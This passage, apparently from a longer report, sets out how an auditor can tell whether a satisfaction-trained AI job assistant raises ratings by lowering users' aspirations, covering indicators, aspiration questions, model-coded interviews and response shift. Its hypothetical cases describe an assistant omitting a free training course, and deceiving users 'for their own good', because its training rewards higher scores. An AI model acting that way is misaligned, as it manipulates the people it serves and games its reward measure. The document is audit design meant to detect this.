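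That doesn't justify discouraging everyone, though. Mueller and colleagues also found that beliefs respond too little to real differences in prospects. Suppose two people have true chances of 20% and 60% of finding work within three months, but estimate them at 50% and 60%. Telling both to be realistic would help the first but mislead the second, whose estimate is already accurate. The study also concerns predictions about finding any job at all, so it doesn't support lowering what people want from a job.

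### Two versions of the advice to Nadia

Suppose a different version of the assistant tells Nadia: "Employers here won't accept your diploma until you take an eight-month course. We pay for it, and six in ten people who finish find laboratory work within three months, at around €2,400. Care homes are hiring now at €1,900." Nadia thinks about it for a week, chooses the care home and again rates her work 8.

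In both versions, she has the same job, pay and rating, and she gave up an option within reach. But this time the assistant gave her the facts she needed, and she would learn nothing new if someone explained its influence to her, so its advice is not suppression even if it raises the average score. An auditor who checked only whether the option was within reach would treat the two versions alike.

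The original advice probably does badly on all four questions. It left out the free course, which most advisers would mention and which often leads to the work she wanted. The training also gives the assistant a reason to leave it out, because people who take the course are still studying at the six-month survey and may rate their work situation low, while those working in care homes already earn wages. Even the remark that people are happier once they give up may rest on ratings that the same training helped to produce. Most people in Nadia's position would probably object to losing a qualification because it would come two months after the survey. Even if she didn't mind, the auditor should count the advice as suppressive, because the assistant will give the same advice to the next technician.

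### Paternalism and who sets the criteria

The four questions restrict what the service may do to Nadia and leave her free to choose either job, so an auditor can use them without ranking laboratories above care homes. If an auditor did rank them that way, a service manager could fairly object that Nadia is content, and that the auditor who calls her contentment a problem is claiming to know better than she does what she should want.

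The assistant can also be paternalistic. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, warn that a system rewarded for good outcomes will learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by leaving out facts so that someone abandons a doomed business plan. They would require honesty whatever the benefit of deception, but would let the system choose how and when to break bad news, as an honest clinician does. Some cases remain hard to judge because there is no sharp line between emphasis and omission. The criteria can settle many of them by treating tone as the assistant's choice and a missing option as a fault.

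Some paternalism remains if the criteria set a floor, such as a rule that the assistant may never encourage anyone to accept pay below the legal minimum. Khader answers this charge by arguing that outsiders should work out the aims with the people affected. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this persuasive where people do want to flourish, and notes that Khader admits that cases where they don't are difficult. An auditor should keep any such floor low and state openly that it is a value judgment.

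In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that anyone who measures flourishing should first make the beneficiaries, baselines and decision procedure explicit, so that formulas don't hide choices about values. For the job assistant, the developers shouldn't make those choices, because the criteria will be used to judge their work. The service shouldn't make them alone either, since it may save money when people take the first available job. A panel in which job seekers hold at least half the seats could decide what users are entitled to hear and which influences they would accept. The panel should include people who have never used the assistant. Labor-market specialists can supply evidence on what is within users' reach, and the auditor can turn the panel's decisions into questions that two people working independently would answer the same way.

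The auditor then deposits the dated text with someone outside the service before opening the data. If a criterion later proves unworkable, for instance because the course closed halfway through the trial, the auditor can amend it but should publish the result under both the old and new wording.

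## Choosing objective conditions and capability indicators

Written criteria help an auditor judge a piece of advice, but they don't show whether users' lives are improving as their ratings rise. To check that, the auditor has to pair the satisfaction score with other measures. If the job assistant helps people into better work, their ratings and pay should both rise. If only the ratings rise, there is a divergence between two measures that would move together if users' lives were improving.

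A badly chosen paired indicator can create a divergence where nothing is wrong, or hide a real one. Health research has examples of both.

### Kerala and Bihar

*Health* (Sen, 2002) compared self-reported health with life expectancy across Indian states. Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longest life expectancy, about 74 years, yet it also had by far the highest rate of reported illness, even among people of the same age. States with low life expectancy and very poor schools and medical services, such as Bihar, had the lowest rates. Americans reported more illness than Keralites when compared disease by disease. Judging health by these reports alone would therefore rank Bihar above both Kerala and the United States.

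Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and access to doctors learn to recognize treatable conditions that they might otherwise consider natural. Similarly, a job seeker who has never heard of a free course won't complain about missing it.

*Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2022) found that Kerala stayed at the top for reported illness in national surveys from 1973–74 to 2014. But ranking states by how long the reported illnesses lasted almost reversed the order, with Bihar and similar states near the top and Kerala near the bottom. Perhaps people in Bihar report only serious illnesses, or wait longer for treatment.

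Sen's explanation also fits comparisons between individuals less well. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2009 analysis in which Indians with no schooling were about two and a half times as likely as the most educated to report having been sick in the previous 15 days. But another study found that within Kerala, the highest-spending group was 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending group. An auditor therefore can't assume that the worst-off users complain least, and needs to measure both conditions and complaints for the same people.

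*The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared Indians' own reports of hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people. The reports substantially understated both conditions. Since hypertension often causes no symptoms, this is better evidence that people don't know about a problem than that they have come to accept it.

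### Guatemala and Chile

In her remarks on the World Bank blog, Graham describes Guatemalans as more satisfied with their health care than Chileans, although Guatemalan children live shorter lives and are likely to die of preventable diseases. She gives no figures there, but *Beyond Facts*, an Inter-American Development Bank report that uses Gallup's 2007 poll, reports that less than half of Chileans were satisfied with health care in their area.

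Lifespan is a rather imprecise indicator to pair with satisfaction with health care, because it also depends on food, water and violence, so people could die young even in a country with decent clinics. A better indicator would be whether a child with a fever can see a nurse that day.

People's ratings of services are sometimes accurate. Gallup found that 22% of people in eastern India, which includes Bihar, were satisfied with access to affordable health care, compared with 64% elsewhere in the country. People who don't recognize an illness may still notice that a doctor is hard to find or too expensive.

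### What makes a suitable partner

Auditors have no ready-made list of objective conditions and capability indicators. The OECD noted in 2020 that there was no internationally standardized way to survey households about the access, responsiveness and quality that underlie their satisfaction with public services. An auditor can start with three requirements for choosing indicators.

**The measure must concern the same part of life as the rating.** The employment service asks about people's work situation, so pay and hours are relevant but blood pressure isn't. Pay alone would be too narrow. If the assistant helps parents find shorter working days, their satisfaction may rise while their pay falls, and an auditor could explain this only with a record of hours.

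**The indicator must respond within the audit period.** Suppose Nadia, the laboratory technician, could start at the care home after one month, or take the eight-month course and start in a laboratory after ten. By the end of the first year, she would have earned 11 × €1,900 = €20,900 at the care home or 2 × €2,400 = €4,800 at the laboratory. At €500 more a month, she would need another 32 months in the laboratory to make up the difference. Judged by total earnings, the suppressive advice would therefore look better until her fourth year. Judged by current monthly pay, the laboratory would look better from the eleventh month, which is still too late for the six-month survey.

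**The measure must lie outside the system's control.** The assistant should be able to change it only by changing the user's situation. A count of "goals achieved" fails this test if the assistant helps users set their goals, because it can suggest easier ones. Tax office payroll records pass. The auditor should also use held-out measures, which neither the system nor its developers can ever use for training. If developers rewarded the assistant for users' recorded pay, for instance, pay would no longer be an independent check.

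A fact can meet all three requirements and still be hard to interpret. In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) compared older people's ratings of their health with facts such as hospital stays and amputations, and found that women in different regions translated their health into ratings differently. Anchoring vignettes, in which people also rate invented characters, are one way to correct for this. They treat a hospital stay as objective because people are unlikely to forget it, but acknowledge that someone who is seriously ill may stay at home because the hospital is too far away or costs too much. So a record of what people did, such as a hospital stay, doesn't show what other options they had.

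### Conditions and options

Objective conditions are facts about a person's situation, such as pay, hours and contract length, that an auditor can check without asking how the person feels about them. Capability indicators measure what a person is able to do or be, including options not taken. For a job seeker, these include the offers available, the training open to her and her ability to refuse a job. *Do capability and functioning differ* (Al-Janabi, 2017) explains the distinction with Sen's example of a person who is starving and another who is fasting. Both may be equally badly nourished, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

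Suppose Omar and Pavel both take warehouse jobs at €1,850 a month on one-year contracts. Omar applied to warehouses, bus companies and a rail depot, and chose from three offers. The assistant told Pavel that people with his record do best in warehouses, so he applied only there and got one offer. Their objective conditions are identical, but an audit can already detect the difference in their offers. Their pay may diverge if the warehouse closes, because Omar has other employers to call, but perhaps not until long after the audit.

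Pavel might have received fewer offers because a very good one came early and he sensibly stopped looking. The auditor should therefore record what each offer paid and when it came. A fall in the number of offers is stronger evidence that he had fewer options if the best offer also got worse.

Training needs a different measure because Nadia is entitled to the course whether or not the assistant mentions it, so the number of courses users qualify for would be the same in both groups. But if the assistant doesn't mention the course, she may not know about it. The auditor can test this knowledge by showing users a list of courses, some of them invented, and asking which ones the service would pay for in their case. These answers are right or wrong, so lower aspirations can't change what counts as correct.

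However, Nadia learns from the question that the course may exist. The auditor should ask it after the six-month satisfaction rating, put it to perhaps 500 randomly chosen people in each group, and leave those people out of later comparisons of pay. If about half of them recognize a course they are entitled to, the auditor has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a nine-percentage-point difference between the groups. The auditor should then give everyone asked the correct answers.

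### A questionnaire about capability

Auditors can also ask people directly what they are able to do. One of the best-known general questionnaires is ICECAP-A, which has five items with four possible answers each. Al-Janabi, Flynn and Coast (2011), *Development of a self-report measure of capability wellbeing for adults*, built it from interviews with 36 adults in the UK about what mattered in their lives, and interviewed 18 of them again to find wording that people understood.

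| Item | Highest answer | Lowest answer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling settled and secure | In all areas of life | In none | Continuity in work, friendships and home, without constant worry |
| Love, friendship and support | Can have a lot | Can't have any | Close relationships and people to call on |
| Being independent | Completely | Not at all | Looking after oneself, privacy and making one's own decisions |
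| Achievement and progress | In all aspects of life | In none | Moving forward, reaching goals and getting recognition |
| Enjoyment and pleasure | Can have a lot | Can't have any | Anything from quiet pleasures to excitement |

The middle answers are "many" and "a few" for security, independence and achievement, and "quite a lot" and "a little" for the other two. For love and enjoyment, the developers avoided a top answer such as "all that I want" because it would measure preferences instead of capabilities. This helps an auditor, since a person whose wants had shrunk could truthfully tick "all that I want". Shrunken wants can still affect answers to the achievement item, because users decide what counts as an aspect of their life. Once Nadia has given up on the laboratory, she may tick the top answer without considering the laboratory at all.

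Al-Janabi's later study suggests that people's answers do depend on what they have seen and done. He asked 943 relatives of people who had had meningitis to report what they were able to do and what they actually did in each of the five areas. The two answers matched in 86% of cases. In 12%, people said they could do more than they did, and in 2% they said they did more than they could, which is logically impossible. The answers differed most often on achievement, where 17% of people said they could do more than they did.

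People in poor health were more likely than others to report such a difference. Al-Janabi suggests they may remember what they did when they were well. People with degrees reported higher capability than those without, though both groups did about the same. Graduates may have more choices, or they may be better at distinguishing between the two questions. The study didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether capability reports adapt. But if people judge their capabilities partly from memory and knowledge, an assistant that hides an option can leave those reports unchanged, or even raise them.

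*Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explores how answers vary when several other people complete the questionnaire about the same person. An auditor could ask a caseworker who hasn't read the user's conversations with the assistant to complete it about the user. This would avoid the user's adaptation, but a caseworker who expects little of foreign-trained applicants would answer with that prejudice. ICECAP-A is therefore useful as a supplement, but a high score doesn't prove that the assistant isn't suppressing the user's aspirations.

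### A set for the job assistant

The auditor could follow both groups for a year using the measures below. Questions about aspirations belong in the audit too, but they measure what people want, not what they have or could get.

| Measure | Kind | Source | When it should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay, with zero for people out of work | Objective condition | Payroll tax records | From month 2 for quick jobs, around month 12 for jobs that need a long search or training |
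| Weekly hours and contract length | Objective condition | Employment contracts | When the person starts work, checked at months 6 and 12 |
| Offers and what they paid | Capability indicator | Offer letters, with a sample checked by employers | Months 2 to 6 |
| Funded training that the user qualifies for and knows about | Capability indicator | Course list checked against the service's rules | Within weeks, tested just after the six-month rating |
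| Weeks the user could afford to keep looking after refusing a job | Capability indicator | Interviews, with savings and benefits checked for a sample | Months 1 to 6 |
| ICECAP-A | Self-reported capability | Survey at the start and at months 6 and 12 | Months 6 to 12, if at all |

The pay measure counts people without jobs as earning zero, because average pay among employed people can fall when an assistant helps more people into work. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 people in the comparison group have jobs, at an average of €2,000. If the assistant helps another 200 people into jobs at €1,600 and changes nothing else, average pay among its employed users will be €1,933. This looks like a loss, though nobody earns less. Averaged over all 2,000 people in each group, pay is €1,000 in the comparison group and €1,160 among users. Counting the zeros has its own bias, because it rewards an assistant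 for getting people to take the first job they find. The auditor should therefore compare pay again at month 12 and look at offers and training in the meantime.

Benefit rules affect a person's ability to refuse a job as much as savings do. If the service stops her payments when she turns down an offer, she may have little real choice even with three offers. An assistant that helps her claim a housing allowance would improve her position even if she ends up in the same job.

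### Whether the list imposes values

A user might object that the auditor has no right to decide that high pay, long contracts and many offers make a good life. Al-Janabi describes a similar objection by the economist Robert Sugden, that imposing any structure on people's opportunities restricts what they might wish to choose. Even supporters of the capability approach disagree about how to list capabilities. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* notes that Nussbaum prefers a fixed set for all contexts, while Sen thinks each context needs its own.

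The audit doesn't need to settle this, because it uses the list to detect a divergence between two groups, not to score individual lives. It doesn't count a father who takes lower pay to work near his son's school as a failure. Random assignment should put about as many such fathers in one group as in the other, so their choices alone won't produce a large gap. If the satisfaction-trained assistant's users are happier but have lower pay and know of fewer courses, the auditor has a reason to find out why. The assistant may have told more parents about jobs near schools, which would be good advice.

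For the same reason, the auditor should report each measure separately instead of combining them into an index. An index needs weights, which rank some lives above others. ICECAP-A has UK weights, and *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* applied them to parents in China because no Chinese weights existed.

This reply still depends partly on values, because the list of measures determines what the audit can miss. Some of the people interviewed for ICECAP-A cared about living in a just world. Its developers left this out, partly because they doubted it would help evaluate something like a new drug, and partly because it might outweigh everything else. An auditor will make similar omissions. For example, if the assistant persuaded people to stop minding two-hour commutes, none of the measures in the table would reveal it. The panel of job seekers that helps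 write the criteria should therefore also be able to add measures before the trial begins.

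## Measuring aspirations and reference points directly

Pay records and offer letters can show whether a user's situation has improved, but not whether she now wants less. The auditor has to learn that by asking her or watching what she chooses. Researchers have several ready-made questions for this, but each measures something slightly different, and people often misunderstand them.

### Questions that ask for a sum of money

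The income evaluation question gives people labels, from "very bad" to "very good", and asks what monthly income they would attach to each one in their own circumstances. Stutzer measured income aspirations by the answers for "sufficient", one of six labels in the Swiss survey. That survey asked about household income before taxes, but another version that he quotes asks about net income. If the employment service asked about income before taxes at sign-up and net income six months later, the change in wording would make nearly everyone seem to want less.

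The Swiss interviewers also asked the minimum income question, in which people give the household income they would consider "an absolute minimum in order to make ends meet" without going into debt. The amount has to cover rent, insurance and taxes. The average answer was 3,966 francs, only about 10% below the average "sufficient" income.

An auditor can use the two questions together. If a user moves to a cheaper flat, both of her answers should fall. If only the income she calls sufficient falls, her standards have probably changed rather than her costs. This is only a rough check, because people's idea of the minimum can also fall in hard times, as it did in Russia.

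Both answers also depend on what people already earn. If the Swiss link between actual and sufficient income holds when one person's income changes, a user whose household income fell by 20% would name a sufficient income about 9% lower, even if the assistant had never mentioned pay. The auditor should therefore ask both at six months and earlier, when most people in both groups are still looking for work.

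Stutzer mentions another approach, which counts how many goods, such as a car or a holiday home, people consider part of the good life. Its weakness is that two people who both want a holiday home may have very different prices in mind.

None of these questions covers what a person is trying to achieve. Auditors of a job assistant can ask people about this directly, for example with the question "What monthly pay would you like to reach in the next two years, and think worth trying for?"

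### The lowest pay a person would accept

A job seeker's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which they would take a job, can fall when their aspirations haven't changed. This limits its use as a measure of aspirations, though it seems a natural one.

Suppose Ana can start a job now and keep it for twelve months. Or she can wait a month on benefits of *b* and then work for eleven months at the pay she thinks she will find, *m*. If she cares only about her total income over the year, her reservation wage *w* is the pay at which both choices give her the same amount:

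*w* = (*b* + 11*m*) / 12

With benefits of €1,000 and predicted pay of €2,200, she should accept €2,100 or more. If the assistant correctly tells her that she will probably find only €1,900, her reservation wage falls to €1,825, though she may still want €2,200 as much as before. Lower benefits also reduce her reservation wage, but by less. With benefits of €400 and predicted pay of €2,200, it would be €2,050. Real job seekers also think about risk, distance and how long their savings will last, but these too can change without any change in what they want.

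A lower reservation wage is therefore a sign of suppression only if changes in people's predictions and finances can't explain it. It is still worth measuring because it affects which offers people accept. An independent interviewer should ask about it, since people may give the employment service a low figure for fear of losing their benefits if they seem too choosy. The question should specify the hours and the distance from home. Otherwise a user who has started to consider part-time work will seem to have lowered her reservation wage.

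### Aspirations in several parts of life

A person can lower one aspiration while raising another. A sales manager who retrains as a nursery teacher aspires to less pay but more interesting work, and a question about pay alone would measure only the lowered aspiration.

Bernard and Taffesse (2012), in *Measuring Aspirations*, developed an instrument for Ethiopia that covers several dimensions of life and combines them with weights that differ from person to person. They tested it by repeating the questions to see whether people gave similar answers, and by randomly varying the questionnaires, the interviewers' qualifications and the information available to respondents. They found strong support for the instrument but warn that it needs experienced interviewers who can probe. An auditor who sends the same questions through an app can't assume that they will work as well. An auditor who uses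 interviewers should assign them to users at random, so that one group doesn't get the better ones.

For the job assistant, an index of this kind could be:

index = sum over dimensions of weight × (aspiration − average) / standard deviation

The average and standard deviation come from all 4,000 job seekers at sign-up, so a value of 1 means a person wants one standard deviation more than that average. To set the weights, each person divides ten points among pay, kind of work, hours and so on. Since people choose their own weights, the auditor doesn't have to rank their lives. Having to do that was the objection to combining objective conditions into an index.

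But the weights can change too. Suppose Nadia, the laboratory technician, wants pay one standard deviation above the average and average hours. At sign-up she gives pay eight points and hours two, so her index is 0.8. Six months later she wants the same pay and hours but gives pay three points and hours seven, so her index falls to 0.3. The auditor should use the sign-up weights to calculate the index both times and report changes in the weights separately. Those changes may be important in themselves, because an assistant can also raise ratings by persuading people that pay doesn't matter.

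Repeating the questions after a week or two shows how much of a later change could be noise. Suppose pay aspirations have a standard deviation of €500, and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7. The difference between a person's two answers will then have a standard deviation of €500 × √(2 × 0.3), or about €390. If these differences follow a bell curve, about 200 people in a group of 2,000 will seem to have lowered their aspirations by €500 or more, even if no one's aspirations have really changed.

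The group averages are much more precise. If the correlation between answers at sign-up and at six months is also 0.7, the auditor can estimate the difference between the two groups to within about €22 by adjusting for the sign-up answers. A fall in one user's answer is a reason to read her conversations, but only comparing the groups can show that the assistant caused such falls.

### What will happen and what should happen

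Predictive and normative expectations respond to different things. *Managing Citizens' Expectations of Public Service Performance* (James, 2011) studied both in British local government. In a field experiment, news of excellent performance raised people's predictions about a service, and news of poor performance lowered them by more, but neither changed their views of how well the service ought to perform. Such information may therefore be a poor way to change what people think they are owed, although Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu describe a 2011 experiment by James as using it for that purpose.

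James also compared people's expectations with how services had performed. Better past performance was associated with higher predictions and higher standards for excellent service, but not with views about the lowest acceptable level. He concludes that poor service is more likely to make people dissatisfied than passively accepting. This is mildly reassuring about bad services, but less so about an assistant that can talk to people every week about what they should accept.

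A Danish panel didn't measure the two kinds of expectation separately, though it is sometimes read as showing the same split between them. In *Citizen Expectations and Satisfaction Over Time*, Hjortskov (2019) followed parents of schoolchildren from 2011 to 2013. Their earlier expectations strongly predicted their later ones, while their views of how well the school had performed had a less consistent influence. He suggests that expectations are stable because they contain values about how schools ought to perform. That is reasonable, but people might also stick to their predictions out of habit, or because schools change slowly.

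*Citizen Satisfaction* (Larsen 2016), a thesis by the same researcher, found that one extra point of satisfaction in 2011 went with an increase of 0.014 to 0.057 points in this panel's expectations in 2013, on five-point scales. The link was no longer statistically significant when Larsen compared children within the same family. Even so, there is no sign that satisfied people normally come to expect less. If the job assistant's users become more satisfied and expect less, the auditor should look for a cause other than satisfaction.

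Asking separately about what people think will happen and what they think should happen is hard, because many people don't notice the difference. Larsen gave 1,591 Americans a standard question meant to measure predictions, which asks people to think back a few years and rate how high their expectations of a service were. 65.6% understood it as a question about what the service should be like. Even among those who normally took "expect" to mean "think will happen", 61.9% read it that way. People understood a question about how often the service should be excellent much better, and only 11.9% misread it as asking for a prediction.

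Larsen describes an earlier study in which asking the predictive and normative questions together worked as a remedy with students, but he concludes from his own test that it makes the problem worse. He told people about an invented town whose administrator promised either good or poor services. These messages changed people's predictions but not their normative expectations, which agrees with James's experiment. But among those who read the promise of poor services, people who saw both questions gave much higher predictions than people who saw only the predictive one. Thinking about what the town should provide had apparently raised their predictions. *Interpreting expectations*, the journal version, reaches the same conclusion.

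The auditor can avoid this by asking a random half of each group what they predict and the other half what they think they are owed. This leaves 1,000 answers to each question per group instead of 2,000, which raises the smallest difference the audit can reliably detect from about 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations. Leaving out the word "expect" also helps, since "How likely is it that, a year from now, you will earn €2,200?" is hard to mistake for a question about fairness.

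### What a fall in each would mean

A fall in users' predictions may only mean that they have become more realistic, since many job seekers start out too optimistic. The auditor can check this by comparing predictions with outcomes. Suppose users think they have a 30% chance of reaching a certain pay within a year if they keep trying. If about 30% of similar people in the comparison arm who keep trying succeed, the assistant has left its users with accurate expectations. If 50% succeed, it has made them too pessimistic. The prediction has to assume continued effort, because someone who has given up will correctly predict that she won't succeed.

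Results can't show whether people's normative expectations are correct. Since James and Larsen both found that messages about performance did not change normative expectations, a fall in these expectations among the assistant's users would be a stronger reason to look for suppression in its messages. It would not be proof because, as Larsen notes, people probably temper their views of what should happen by what they think a provider can afford. Someone who learns how little money a small care home has might reasonably decide that it owes her less.

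Comparisons with other people may affect both kinds of expectation. In *Experimental evidence on the determinants of citizens’ expectations toward public services*, Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Favero and Kim in which comparisons with the past and with others changed what people predicted and what they thought should happen. If a user is told that most people with a foreign diploma settle for care work, that comparison could change her sense of what she is owed more than a table of wages would, even if both are accurate.

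In their own experiments, Bellé and colleagues told people that waiting times for a public service were longer or shorter than a social reference point, and people's predictions moved in the same direction. Irrelevant numbers affected predictions too. They also describe a classic experiment in which students watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated the percentage of African nations in the United Nations. The median guess was 45% when the wheel stopped at 65, and 25% when it stopped at 10. The auditor should therefore leave example sums and pay ranges out of the questionnaire, and ask both groups the questions in the same order.

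If users' aspirations fall while their predictions stay the same, they still think they could get the better job but no longer want it. That may be a genuine change of mind, as with the sales manager, or the result of an assistant disparaging what they used to want. Only their reasons and the messages they received can help distinguish the two.

### How stable aspirations are

Researchers interviewed 400 young people in San Juan de Lurigancho, a poor district of Lima, about their aspirations in 2017, when they were 18 or 19, and again in early 2020. The researchers asked directly what the young people wanted in education, work and migration, because direct questions had proved more reliable than guessing aspirations from the minimum income people say they need.

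Nine in ten of the job seekers had been through at least one serious setback, such as a robbery, an illness in the family or a parent leaving home. Yet those with many setbacks had aspirations as high as the others', and the averages for all three aspirations showed no statistically significant change between the interviews. If aspirations are this stable among job seekers, a 20% fall in six months would be very unusual.

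Although the averages were stable, only about half of the young people kept the same aspirations. The rest split evenly between those who raised them and those who lowered them, so about a quarter wanted less than before. An auditor without a comparison group might blame an assistant for changes that would have happened anyway.

The education question was also too coarse to show small changes. It had four levels, and at the first interview 88% of the young people chose one of the top two, university or a postgraduate degree. Someone who had hoped to become a professor and now hoped only to finish a master's degree would have given the same answer twice. The researchers also lost touch with 99 of the 400 participants, and those 99 had started with slightly lower educational aspirations. The participants were teenagers with most of their choices ahead of them, whereas an unemployed bookkeeper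 of 50 may give up more easily, or hold on to an idea of her work that she formed decades ago.

### Watching what people choose

People sometimes say they want a better job because it sounds ambitious, or say they don't because they are tired of being asked. The auditor can compare their answers with what they do.

**Applications.** The service records which vacancies people apply for and what those vacancies pay. But the assistant chooses which vacancies to show them, so if they start applying for lower-paid jobs, the cause may be its selection rather than a change in what they want. The auditor could show everyone in both groups the same 20 real vacancies, ask them to pick three, and send their applications to the employers. Their choices would then have consequences, and the assistant would have no influence over the list.

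People also avoid jobs they think they can't get. Before users and the comparison group choose, the auditor should ask both groups to estimate their chance of getting an interview for a few of the vacancies. If the estimates are similar but users still pick lower-paid jobs, low confidence is a less likely explanation.

**Taking up a better option.** After showing people the correct answers to the test about funded courses, the auditor can count how many qualifying people enroll. If the assistant's users knew less about the courses than the comparison group but enroll just as often once they hear about them, the assistant has kept information from them without changing what they want. If they enroll less often even with the same facts, it may have changed what they want as well. With 500 people in each group, all of whom qualify, and about 30% of the comparison group enrolling, this comparison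 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points.

Refusing a course isn't proof of lower aspirations. By the time the course is offered, some users will have jobs they would have to leave, and the assistant may have helped them find those jobs sooner. The auditor can reduce this problem by repeating the test with new job seekers after only a few weeks, or by offering evening courses.

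**Effort after reaching a target.** People often relax once they have what they were aiming for. If Ana wants a job that pays €2,200, she will probably keep applying after an offer of €1,800 and slow down after one of €2,200. The auditor can count each person's applications in the weeks before and after an offer, and compare the pay at which users and the comparison group stop looking. The count should include only applications that people choose to make themselves, because the assistant may also apply for jobs on their behalf.

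The stopping point is the weakest of the three measures. Someone may stop searching when she is offered €1,800 because her rent is due, and the people who get such offers may differ between the groups. For example, if the assistant steers its least confident users toward warehouse jobs, they will get low offers and accept them quickly. A lower stopping point is useful mainly when it matches the survey results.

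### Interviews coded by language models

A questionnaire can record only the aspirations its author thought of. In an open interview, Nadia might say that she misses the precision of laboratory work, or that she would go back if someone showed her how. A question about monthly pay would not capture either answer. But reading thousands of interviews takes people months, so an auditor may want to use a language model to sort them.

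The auditor writes a codebook that defines, for instance, what counts as naming a goal, pursuing it or giving it up. People code some of the interviews, and the model codes all of them using the same codebook. The usual check is how often the model agrees with the human coders, but even when agreement is high, the results can be seriously biased if the model makes different errors about different groups.

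Suppose 60% of the assistant's users and 60% of the comparison group still have an ambitious goal. The model recognizes 90% of these goals in the comparison group but only 80% among the users, who have picked up the assistant's cautious way of speaking and talk about "a realistic next step". In both groups, it wrongly finds an ambitious goal in 10% of the interviews that contain none. It will therefore find ambition in 58% of the comparison group (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) but only 52% of the users (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1). The auditor would see a six-point fall in ambition that never happened, even though the model classified 84% of the users' interviews and 90% of the others correctly. A model could also mistake cheerful phrases picked up from the assistant for ambition, which would hide a real fall.

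Coding more interviews with the same model won't remove this bias. Instead, the auditor should have people code a random sample from each group without knowing which group the interviews come from, and then correct the model's result for that group:

corrected share = model's share in all interviews + (human share − model's share in the sample)

In the example, the correction adds two points for the comparison group and eight for the users, which returns both to 60%. But with 300 human-coded interviews per group, the correction to the difference is uncertain by about six points either way, as much as the false gap. Reducing that uncertainty to three points would take about 1,200 human-coded interviews per group. Using a language model therefore saves less work than it seems to when the difference in ambition is small.

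The correction also assumes that the human coders are right, but they too may mistake modest phrasing for a lack of ambition, especially when a user's first language differs from their own. The auditor should include coders who share the users' languages and backgrounds, and ask some users whether the coding matches what they meant.

### A short questionnaire for the job assistant

An interviewer who works for the auditor can ask the following questions at sign-up (before the first conversation with the assistant) and again two and six months later. At six months, the satisfaction rating should come first, because thinking about lost hopes could lower it. The question about giving up work applies only to the later interviews.

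| Question | Reason for asking it |
|---|---|
| What monthly pay would you like to reach in the next two years, and think worth trying for? | Measures the pay aspiration directly |
| What monthly income, before taxes, would you call sufficient for your household? | Gives a reference point comparable with Swiss data |
| What is the least your household needs each month to make ends meet without debt? | Helps separate lower standards from lower costs |
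| What is the lowest monthly pay you would accept for a full-time job within 45 minutes of home? | Shows which offers people are likely to turn down |
| *Random half:* If you kept trying, how likely is it, from 0 to 100, that you would be earning the pay you named at sign-up a year from now? | Measures a prediction that the auditor can check against results |
| *Other half:* What monthly pay should someone with your training and experience receive for full-time work? | Measures what people think they are owed, without influencing the predictions |
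| Divide ten points among pay, kind of work, hours, security and learning, according to how much each matters to you. | Shows whether people have stopped caring about something they still lack |
| What work would you most like to be doing in five years, and what have you done towards it this month? | Lets people name goals that the other questions miss, and describe their efforts |
| Is there any work you have stopped hoping for since you signed up? What changed your mind? | Records people's own reasons, which the auditor can compare with their conversations |

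The auditor should compare answers to the last question with what the same people said at sign-up, because memories of past wants are unreliable. The auditor should also give "I don't know" its own code instead of counting it as a missing answer. Someone who named a laboratory job in January and can't name any job in July may have lost an aspiration, and an average of the remaining answers would leave her out.

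## Separating lower standards from a changed use of the rating scale

Direct questions can show that the assistant's users want less than the comparison group does, but they can't show that this is why the users' ratings rose. The cause may instead be a scale shift, in which a user feels the same as before but now says 7 where she used to say 6. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists three common doubts about such scales, one of which is that a "6 out of 10" may not mean the same to someone today as it did a year ago.

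The auditor needs to know whether a user's standard fell or only her use of the rating scale changed. In the first case, the service can at least argue that she is happier. In the second, she has gained nothing, and the higher score is a measurement error rather than a sign of suppression.

### Response shift

Health researchers call this problem response shift. They study it partly because people with life-threatening illnesses often report a stable or even improving quality of life. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues examined a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the program as beneficial. Howard attributed this to a change in their idea of what counts as dogmatic.

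Researchers usually distinguish three forms:

- **Recalibration** is a change in a person's internal standard of measurement. Someone rates their back pain 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone and learns what severe pain is like. Now they rate the same back pain 3.
- **Reprioritization** is a change in how much each part of life counts. After a car crash causes permanent disability, relationships may matter more to someone's quality of life than physical functioning.
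- **Reconceptualization** is a change in what a person takes the question to be about. After a depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health.

All three could happen to job seekers. A user who keeps hearing about people in worse jobs may recalibrate and rate her own job higher. If she starts to care more about her colleagues than her pay, she has reprioritized. Nadia, the laboratory technician, may once have counted her prospects as part of her "work situation". If she now counts only her current job, she has reconceptualized the term.

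Recalibration covers both lower standards and a changed use of the rating scale, which the auditor wants to separate. The person with back pain has changed only the number. But some examples in *Response shifting* (2026), Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues' synthesis of 14 interview studies, look more like lower standards. In one study, 15 patients (54%) had changed their idea of a good quality of life after a stem-cell transplant. They expected less than before, and some called their lives good for their age or considering what they had been through.

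Vanier and colleagues propose a more formal definition, in which response shift occurs whenever a change in the score is not fully explained by a change in what the score is meant to measure. To apply this definition, the service has to say what it is trying to measure. A lower standard causes a real change if the service is measuring how satisfied people feel, but a response shift if it is measuring how good their work is.

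### Asking people to rate their past again

Howard's remedy was the then-test. At the follow-up, people rate their present state and then rate their earlier state again. Since they give both ratings on the same day, they presumably use the same standards for both. The difference between these two ratings estimates the real change, and the difference between the new and original ratings of the earlier state estimates the recalibration.

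Suppose job seekers sign up in January, and in July the auditor gets these averages:

| | January rating | July rating | January, rated again in July | Raw gain | Then-test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
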